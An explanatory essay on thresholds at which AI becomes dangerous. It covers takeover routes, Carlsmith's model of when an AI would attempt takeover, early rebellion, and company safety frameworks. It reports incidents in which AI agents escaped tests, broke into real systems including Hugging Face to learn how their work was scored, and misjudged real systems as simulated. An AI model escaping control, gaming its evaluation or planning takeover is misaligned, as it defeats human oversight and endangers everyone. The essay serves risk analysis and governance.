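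Cotra does not think anyone can safely assign this route a very low probability. The possibility makes her forecast harder to check, because slow progress in robotics would count against the robot route but would be little evidence of what a superintelligence could invent. There is almost no direct evidence about that, so estimates mostly reflect how much power a person thinks intelligence brings.

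### Which outcomes require self-sufficiency

According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI that wants to outlast humanity must first become self-sufficient. The paper contrasts this AI with one that kills everybody and itself without any robots, and one that rules the world by forcing people to work for it.

Richards and colleagues think AI's dependence on people would protect humanity. A superintelligence would presumably recognise that it needs people, as people need plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve them. They therefore consider cooperation much more likely than conflict. But an AI could need human labour without needing every human, just as people need plants but still clear forests. Nor would the workers have to be free. If the AI needed 50 million workers, that would be about 0.6 per cent of the world's population.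 The true number would be higher, because workers need others to grow their food and raise their children, but it could still be far below 8.2 billion.

Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks, and could manipulate or coerce people into making them self-sufficient. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult, since the people with the necessary skills live all over the world and the AI would need all of them to cooperate. It would be much easier for an AI that already controlled governments and could pay or threaten workers openly.

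An AI that did not care about its own survival would have no reason to wait until it could survive without human labour. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. This makes an AI acting for its own purposes less worrying, but not one that follows a murderous person's orders or starts a war because of a fault. AI Impacts also acknowledges that some humans kill others and then themselves. Even an AI indifferent to its own survival would usually have to keep running until everyone was dead.

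Richards and colleagues also expect plenty of warning, because fully automating the economy would be a long process and people could intervene at each major step. The steps would be visible, but a robot-run mine or an automated chip factory looks the same whether or not an AI aims to outlive its owners. Companies will want such mines and factories because they save money. A government that wanted to stop at one of these steps would have to give up those savings without any sign of danger from the mine or factory itself.

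## How the properties combine into a threshold

How much of one property an AI would need depends on what else it has. An AI that rules through human workers doesn't need robots, and one whose owner has connected it to a power station doesn't need to hack into it. Most estimates of the danger assume either a chain of conditions that must all hold or a set of alternative routes, any one of which would be enough.

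### Conditions that must all hold

Carlsmith broke the path to existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps. His probability for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected superforecasters' answers on the same steps, which Carlsmith discusses in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

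| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
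| This goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith originally reported his result as about 5 per cent. Low and high guesses at each step gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent without giving new figures for the steps.

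Most of the steps concern what people will build and what the AI will try to do. The fifth deals most directly with whether an attempt could succeed. Carlsmith notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of conquest, but he thinks a world that had let matters go that far would be in serious trouble. The superforecasters were much more confident that people would stop the AI. If Carlsmith had used their 5 per cent for the fifth step and kept his other figures, his total would have been 0.6 per cent.

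He moved only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust forecasters about the distant future, where their record is less proven. Similar totals can also hide this kind of disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two illustrative scenarios, based on the public estimates of Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, that reach totals of 20 and 15 per cent from very different component probabilities.

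Multiplying many steps may also push an estimate down artificially. Six steps at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent, but a forecaster who hesitates to go above 80 per cent gets 26. People may also fail to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true. When the superforecasters estimated the chance of all six steps directly, they gave 1 per cent, five times the product of their separate answers. (Part of the difference may arise because medians of separate answers do not have to multiply to the median total.)

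A catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps were false. For example, somebody might build such an AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two. He leaves out cases in which people use AI to take power for themselves.

### Routes that can replace one another

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that a variety of advanced capabilities could be enough to pose an existential risk, even in AI below human level. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* extends this idea beyond capabilities, building scenarios from different combinations of alternatives. An AI might become powerful by improving itself, by gaining one crucial capability, or because people gradually hand work over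 to machines. It might escape, or its owner might release it for profit, on principle, or because the owner is desperate and close to death.

The AI might not have to escape. Sotala extends the case of an AI that only advises a company. In this scenario, the AI writes code that quietly sabotages rival AI projects, and the company comes to dominate the world.

A realistic estimate has to combine the two patterns, because a route is open only when all its conditions hold, but one open route is enough. Suppose there are four independent routes, each with four independent conditions that have an even chance of holding. Each route then has a 6.25 per cent chance of being open, and the chance that at least one is open is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.9375⁴).

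Now suppose that every route shares three conditions, perhaps that the AI is misaligned, can plan for weeks and can avoid detection, and that only the last condition differs. The chance falls to about 12 per cent (0.5³ × (1 − 0.5⁴)) and cannot exceed 12.5 per cent, however many routes there are. Blocking a condition that many routes share therefore does the most to prevent a takeover.

Few conditions are shared by every route, because one property can often stand in for another.

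| What the AI lacks | What might stand in for it | Where the substitute falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A person who directs it | One person can direct only so many systems |
| Skill at hacking | Access that the owner has granted | The owner may be able to withdraw it |
| Superhuman intelligence | Many copies running fast | Copies share blind spots and cannot skip physical steps |
| Robots | Hired or coerced workers | Workers can refuse, or report the AI |
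| Independence from human labour | A workforce under its control | The AI cannot outlive the workers for long |

AI could become dangerous earlier if people do the planning for it. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI that is superb at hacking, persuasion and analysis but has no aims of its own. The agency's staff decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures, and the AI carries out the work. If the agency's leaders took permanent control of the world, everyone else would be as powerless as under a hostile AI. The AI would need only one of Carlsmith's three properties, advanced capability, because people would supply the planning and strategic awareness.

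The people and the AI together still have all three properties, so the chain is intact, but the combination calls for different defences. People who direct an AI have to communicate with it and with each other, which leaves traces that investigators can find, and their limited attention restricts how many systems they can manage. Training the AI to obey its operators would not help, because these operators want an obedient AI. Agents can now plan and finish tasks that take a person a week, which weakens the argument that this danger will arrive well before autonomous AI.

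Strength in one property is least able to make up for weakness in another when the outcome is extinction. An AI must meet all four of RAND's conditions to cause extinction, at least if it attacks before it has taken control. Disempowerment leaves much more room for such trade-offs, because people are still there to do whatever the machines cannot.

### A threshold that moves with the defences

An AI's chance of success also depends on the defenses it faces. Carlsmith expects that by the time AI systems are strong enough to compete with humans for power, people will have better ways to detect and resist them, including AI tools. For example, an AI that could break into any bank in 2021 might fail to break into banks in 2030.

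Sienicki and Sienicki describe this relationship as a capability–control gap:

gap = what AI systems can do that matters − people's capacity to control it

Capacity to control means the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, test, monitor, restrict and interrupt what AI does. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the subtraction helps organise questions but can't be calculated. Scoring both from 0 to 1 would not solve this, because 0.6 for hacking skill and 0.6 for monitoring measure different things. Sienicki and Sienicki would assess each kind of failure separately, since a good overall score can hide one that has no safeguard.

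Even with a proper measure, people could not tell from the trend alone whether they were safe. If safeguards are adequate as long as the gap is below 10, a gap that widens from 2 to 5 is still acceptable, but one that narrows from 20 to 15 is not. Control can also weaken without any change in the model, for example when its owner connects it to a new tool that nobody has tested it with.

If danger is relative in this way, the concentration of capability may matter more than its level. Suppose that for every hostile AI there are 1,000 equally capable loyal ones. If they all became twice as capable, the hostile AI would be as outnumbered as before. It would become dangerous if it, or a group it belonged to, grew far more capable than everyone else.

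People who hold this view tend to think such a lead is unlikely, because specialists usually beat generalists. A champion triathlete would lose a relay to a team of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner. The comparison may not apply to AI, since new general-purpose models have often improved at almost everything at once.

The argument also assumes that the 1,000 systems really are loyal. Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and drove most economic growth, even if no single system was far ahead of the others. Having more defenders also helps only if they can respond in time. For example, a thousand loyal AIs could do little about an engineered disease that had already spread around the world.

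### Why the danger could rise steeply

It might seem natural to score each property and multiply the scores. Sienicki and Sienicki reject this as a general rule because a single zero would make the whole result zero. A system that acts once and then stops has no persistence, yet the damage could last. They suggest an S-shaped curve instead, in which properties can reinforce each other without each being indispensable:

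score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u))

Here u is the weighted sum of the properties and the products of pairs of them, plus a constant. For example, with only capability (c) and access (a), each from 0 to 1, u could be −6 + 2c + 2a + 8ca. These numbers are invented. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that nobody has fitted such a curve to evidence and that the score is not a probability.

| Capability | Access | Score |
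|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.91 |

The score never jumps, but most of the rise happens within a short range. Capability alone barely raises the score. With full access, the score passes 0.5 at a capability of 0.4, but with access of 0.4, it does so only at a capability of 1. Even in this simple model, the level of capability at which danger begins depends on access.

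A commenter on the essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* suggests a mechanism that could produce such a steep rise. In the commenter's view, people who try to conquer the world may face a thousand obstacles, each with a 1 per cent chance of stopping them, rather than a single decisive one. They would then succeed about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). An AI with a 0.5 per cent chance of failing at each obstacle would succeed about once in 150 attempts, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance would succeed 37 per cent of the time.

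Real obstacles vary in difficulty, though, and an AI may be unable to pass some of them. If a plan depends on robots that do not exist, its chance of success is zero no matter how reliably the AI can complete the other steps. The danger would then stay low for a long time and rise abruptly when that obstacle disappeared.

The essay predicts that risk will rise steeply above human level. It argues that around human level, a small change in circumstances could decide whether an AI escapes. People can defeat an AI that exists in only one place by deleting its files, which is far easier than killing a person, but once the AI has copied itself elsewhere, it is much less fragile than any human.

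### When an AI would act

An AI might try to end humanity before it is able to, or never try even if it could succeed. The timing of an attempt matters because a failed one can still kill millions of people and may alert everyone else.

*How dangerous is human-level AI?* argues that an AI would think of taking over the world long before it could do so, just as people can imagine running many more businesses than they could manage. It then considers which of the things that keep humans from taking over the world would also restrain an AI. Exhaustion probably would not, but competition would, since a human-level AI that started an online business would face rivals as able as itself. Mutual restraint would be harder for an AI to arrange than for people, because an AI that offered a truce would reveal that it had considered attacking, and its owners might switch it off.

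Carlsmith sets out the decision more fully in his 2024 *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. To attempt a takeover deliberately, an AI must make plans, act on them consistently and consider takeover as an option. It must also care about results in the world that are far enough in the future for a takeover to help bring them about. An AI whose only aim is to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes months.

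For an AI that meets these conditions, Carlsmith lists five factors:

- how good its best peaceful option is (B)
- how much it values the world it would rule (W)
- how much it objects to what it would have to do on the way (M)
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed (p)
- how it values an attempt that fails (L)

If the AI weighs these roughly by expected value, it tries when p × (W − M) + (1 − p) × L is greater than B. This means that p, its chance of success, must be greater than (B − L) ÷ (W − M − L). The values below are invented.

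| Case | W | M | L | B | Lowest chance worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| More satisfied with peace | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| Objects strongly to lying or violence | 100 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 86% |
| Dreads failure | 100 | 0 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| Expects its owners to replace it soon | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5% |

AIs with identical abilities could therefore attempt a takeover at very different points. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk leave this out because they assume an AI so powerful that takeover is easy. If success is nearly certain, even a slight preference for ruling is enough reason to try, and if there are many ways to win, the AI can choose one that avoids whatever it objects to. A weaker AI might be able to win only by lying to people or hacking data centres, so training it to avoid those actions could be enough to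 deter it.

Carlsmith hopes that weaker AIs with no good reason to rebel could help people make later systems safe. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* is sceptical of relying on this lack of motive when the AI is central to developing its own successors. People would have to be able to check what the AI has done, and the commenter is not very optimistic about any of the existing proposals for doing so.

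#### Acting too early

Sotala points out that competition could make an AI act on very poor odds. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of winning now and would have a 50 per cent chance in a year, but a rival AI has a 90 per cent chance of taking over before then. Waiting gives it only a 5 per cent chance of winning, so it does better to act at once. In a scenario he calls "The wars of the desperate AIs", many AIs act early for this reason and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

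Sotala suggests that an AI that rebels early might seek only more freedom of action, or a position from which it could resist a stronger AI. Either goal takes less power than world domination, so such a rebellion could happen sooner.

An AI might also be wrong about its chances. A newly trained model has had no opportunity to test itself at anything like a takeover and could greatly overrate its competence. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly decided that it was in a simulation while it was breaking into real systems. A model that can explain away evidence about its surroundings could presumably also explain away evidence about its abilities. If overconfidence is common, the first serious attempt is likely to come from an AI that cannot yet succeed.

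### Whether failed attempts would give enough warning

Some sceptics consider such failures humanity's best protection. They expect AI to have flaws, as all complex software and all people do, especially in tasks it wasn't trained for. They also doubt that an AI could work out a plan for conquest by thought alone. If the plan depended on new proteins, for example, no computer could predict their behaviour exactly, so the AI would need to run experiments, which would take time and might expose it.

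On this view, most AIs that tried to take over would fail. Each failed attempt would reveal the AI's tactics, lead to better security and bring money into safety research. A harmful enough attempt might persuade governments to ban the technology. Humanity wins if the difficulty of takeover grows faster than AI's capabilities.

The total risk from repeated attempts depends heavily on how much faster precautions improve than AI does. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each new generation of AI would double that chance if nothing else changed. If people's precautions only keep pace, halving the chance each time, every attempt has a 1 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds keeps rising as attempts continue, reaching 39 per cent after 50. If the precautions instead divide the chance by three each time, the chance that any attempt ever succeeds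 is less than 3 per cent.

One objection is that companies will train AI in much of what a takeover requires. Running a multinational company takes strategy, persuasion, engineering and computer security, so an AI built for that job would already have some skill at gaining power. The sceptics answer that no human is outstanding at all of these and that AI will probably specialise too. Both sides can find support in today's models, which are good at many things but still very uneven.

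Another objection is that the warning may be of little use. If an AI rebels early because it expects stronger AIs soon, those AIs will be either hostile, which leaves people very little time to use what they have learned, or loyal, in which case people would probably have been safe without the warning. This argument is too simple, because the early rebel may be wrong about what is coming and developers could still change models that are in training. Even so, a warning is worth much less when AI is advancing fast.

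Carlsmith has three further doubts:

- People can recognise a problem without solving it. Penalising an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect.
- Warnings may become rarer as AI improves, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people will notice and stop. Developers could mistake its good behaviour for success.
- Some companies or governments may carry on regardless, for profit or because they think the risk is low, and put pressure on more careful ones to follow.

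He compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments were paying attention by the late 1960s, but emissions continued. But he also notes that accidents at nuclear power stations led several countries to build fewer of them, and that nations have largely held back from human cloning. A frightening enough AI failure might lead to restrictions that seem politically impossible beforehand.

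The break-ins of 2026 are a small test of these arguments, although none was an attempt at takeover. Anthropic tightened its monitoring, and its newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in a simulation of the same exercise, which supports the sceptics. But the simulation copied an exercise that had already gone wrong, so it is weak evidence about other situations. Anthropic also took months to find one of the break-ins, which shows that a warning can go unnoticed for too long to be useful in the meantime.

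### One line, a wide zone or several lines

The evidence fits several thresholds better than one. A system that could help a murderer kill millions might be unable to rule anyone, and one that could rule through human workers might still be decades from surviving without them. The order in which AI crosses these thresholds depends on what people automate and which defences they build.

Each threshold is also more like a zone than a line. The same model can be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another, and two equally capable models may act at different times. Nobody could say exactly where a zone begins, because neither capability nor control has an agreed measure.

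The best argument for a sharp threshold is that some events are hard to reverse, such as an AI first copying itself beyond anyone's ability to delete it, or machines no longer needing human workers. Even these thresholds could be blurred in practice. Cotra expects a period when nobody knows whether AI could manage without people, and an escaped AI might still depend on computers whose owners could switch them off.

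Even a wide dangerous zone may give little warning. The length of task that AI can finish has recently grown about tenfold in a year. At that rate, AI would cross a zone spanning a tenfold range of that ability in about a year, which is less time than many governments take to pass a law. It would probably take much longer if what AI still lacked was robots or factories.

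## Thresholds in company policies, bills and proposals

How dangerous an AI is depends on its abilities, its access and the defences it meets, and no single measure captures all three. But companies need a threshold that someone can check to decide when a model is safe to release, and lawmakers need one to specify which systems a law covers.

The best-known company policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies adopted such policies voluntarily, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. Aguirre wants governments to limit computation. A bill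 in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits.

| Threshold | What it measures | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Skill at biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Safeguards before release (High) or during development too (Critical) |
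| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Autonomy, deception and access | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A published assessment of the risk |
| Anthropic, automated research | Ability to replace researchers, or the pace of AI progress | The same two executives | Stronger security and monitoring, and in some cases outside review |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Dangerous skills, including the ability to evade oversight | The company | Extra security and safeguards |
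| Altman and Brockman's limits | Mainly how well a model predicts text | Not specified | No further increase until safeguards are adequate |
| Aguirre's limits | Computation | Governments | A ban |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and its precursors | Government | A ban |

### What the companies measure

OpenAI's framework aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is far less than extinction or the ten million deaths in Sotala's definition of a catastrophe. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's thresholds long before it could threaten humanity.

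In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it surpasses human research scientists, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024. Autonomous replication has no such threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI made it a research category, which covers risks that the company does not yet understand or cannot yet test well.

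A dispute over the Critical threshold for hacking began in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain much better how the threshold works. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. Another expert suggested that the agents might have needed to exploit a worse kind of flaw to reach Critical, such as one that gives deep control of a computer's operating system.

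OpenAI has since announced that it cannot rule out Critical hacking abilities in a newer model. The standard of proof can matter as much as the definition of the threshold, because a company that waits for proof that a model has crossed the threshold will act later than one that acts as soon as it cannot rule that out.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings comes closer to describing a takeover than any other company's threshold. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive. Such a system meets the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", even if it has no wish to do so and could not cause the catastrophe itself. Anthropic expects the threshold to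 matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in either of two ways. The company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. If a normal year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double pace would bring two years' progress, worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not double the pace, because they would still have to wait for experiments.

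Google DeepMind also has thresholds for AI that greatly accelerates or fully automates AI research. Since February 2025, its framework has included levels for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. This threshold measures the ability to escape control more directly than OpenAI's categories do, but it doesn't consider which systems the model is connected to.

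The companies' thresholds for AI research also differ widely. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's threshold requires twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. METR's central estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic was about twofold. Allowing for the different baselines, that is close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's.

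#### Physical power

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for physical power. Anthropic's comes closest, because its threshold for automated research lists energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where very fast progress could threaten international security. But for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it is easier to assess and probably suits today's models best. It adds that automating AI research could bring rapid progress in the other fields.

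That argument is reasonable for the skill of designing robots, but a test of research ability would not detect robots that an AI already controls. A developer can test its own model, but it may not know how many vehicles or factories its customers have connected to it. Governments are better placed to count these, or to track how many people AI still depends on, as Cotra recommends.

### What a company must do at the line

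Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic thinks any developer whose model crosses the research threshold should make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors do not.

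Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a model past the research threshold, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

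This makes the threshold least binding when competition is closest and companies are most tempted to hurry. A fixed promise to pause would be clearer, but a company that expected to lose its position by keeping the promise might rewrite it, as Anthropic did. An outside body that can hold every developer to the same rule would probably be a better remedy, and Anthropic says its industry-wide standards would work best under third-party governance.

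For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk competitors are already creating. Anthropic must get an outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of its risk report omits important information. The Trust can also require a review, which may be public or private.

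Unless the Trust asks for a review, a lot therefore depends on the company's own conclusion about the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The evidence has also become harder to interpret. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), meaning that they are now so easy that they no longer distinguish one strong model from another. The pace of progress cannot saturate, but it is a late signal, because by the time a company has measured a doubling, it may have been using the models responsible for months.

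### Judging a model to be below the danger level

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models between February and July. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. METR's October review of this rating shows how hard it can be to support a reassuring conclusion, even one that Anthropic and METR both accept.

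Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from eight claims. They include that:

- the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely
- if a model did have such misalignment, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe

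The claims support one another. A simplified version of the argument multiplies the chances that a model is secretly misaligned, that it could carry out serious sabotage and that safeguards would fail to stop it. With invented figures of 20, 1 and 50 per cent, the risk is 0.1 per cent. If a later model could almost certainly carry out the sabotage, raising the second figure to 90 per cent, the risk would be 9 per cent even though its alignment and the safeguards were as good as before.

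In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

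Relying on limited capabilities is reasonable. In its policy, Anthropic expects the argument to start that way, when the risk first becomes plausible, and to draw more on monitoring and on evidence about the models' tendencies as the risk becomes harder to rule out. But capabilities were growing fast, so the strongest part of the argument was likely to fail first. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also says that these could change suddenly in larger models, and that models may recognise tests more often than it realises.

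Other events that summer support METR's doubts about safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models for chemical or biological weapons. One of Anthropic's AI monitors would also have accepted Claude Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning that the systems the model was attacking were simulated.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much more access for its November work on automated research, but in both cases outsiders could not fully check why the evaluators thought the risk was low.

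### Perplexity as a limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. This resembles Sienicki and Sienicki's capability–control gap, since what counts as too capable depends on how well people can control the AI.

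To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores going back to GPT-3.5 a few days earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about which token comes next in a text that it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

In this formula, n is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gave the tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Lower is better for both measures.

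Perplexity has advantages as a limit. Unlike a test of hacking or research, it does not saturate when a model can do every task in the set. A developer can also measure it on the raw model produced by pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore learn that it was near a limit before it trained the model to act as an agent.

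But the scale has no point that corresponds to human ability. For years, language models have been better than people at predicting the next token without being better at most other work. When OpenAI published its scores, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A limit on how far AI may exceed people would need other evidence to connect the scale to human ability.

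Lower perplexity does not always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact model of the usual kind predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. For a simpler example, suppose model A always gives the right token a 40 per cent chance and a wrong one 60 per cent, so its first choice is never correct. Model B gives the right token a 90 per cent chance nine times out of ten, and a one in 100,000 chance the tenth time. B's first choice is correct 90 per cent of the time, yet its perplexity is about 3.5 and A's is 2.5, because a confident mistake raises perplexity so much.

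Comparing models from different companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, its perplexity on that word is 8. Another might split the word into three pieces and give each a probability of 1/2. The whole word still has a probability of 1/8, but the model's perplexity is 2. Companies could avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty per character, but they would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is enough at first to compare each company's models with its own earlier ones. Even those comparisons can be uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of unseen text, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of its graph is partly an effect of the measurement.

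#### What the measure leaves out

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity ignores what a model learns after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Almost all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before they answer. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore hardly have restricted GPT-5.2. Pretraining then began to improve again, with a very large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so the same limit would have stopped GPT-6.2.

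In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit might slow AI progress. He compared the scores of open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If that holds elsewhere, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would hold for the leading companies' private models, especially if the companies could improve them only by methods that perplexity does not measure.

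Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards those methods, above all reinforcement learning. This could make the problem worse, since a model rewarded for its results may learn to get them by improper means. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how a test scored their work. The limit might therefore leave companies with models slightly worse at predicting text but with more training in pursuing goals.

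Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game. Companies normally want a low score, but a company close to a limit would want a higher score. It could leave text similar to the test's out of its training data while the model learned just as much about programming or biology, and a checker who had only the score would not notice.

These objections count against using perplexity alone. Kaplan published Anthropic's scores in response to OpenAI's and offered to work on shared measures, because Anthropic wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Pachocki had also talked about basing the limits on loss together with other measurements. Tests of long tasks, deception and hacking could cover some of what perplexity misses, though each has its own weaknesses.

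#### Who would enforce it

OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that its proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that did not.

OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause set it back against its competitors. This shows that a leading company can pause without a shared rule. But OpenAI paused only after an incident, and a threshold is meant to make companies stop before anything goes wrong. The setback also gives OpenAI a reason to want rules that bind its rivals, though that does not make the rules a bad idea.

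### Limits on computation

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes limits that depend much less on companies' own tests. He wants governments to ban training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations and running any AI system at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Training on that scale needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could check it without understanding the model. Existing laws use computation to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶, but neither law bans models above its threshold.

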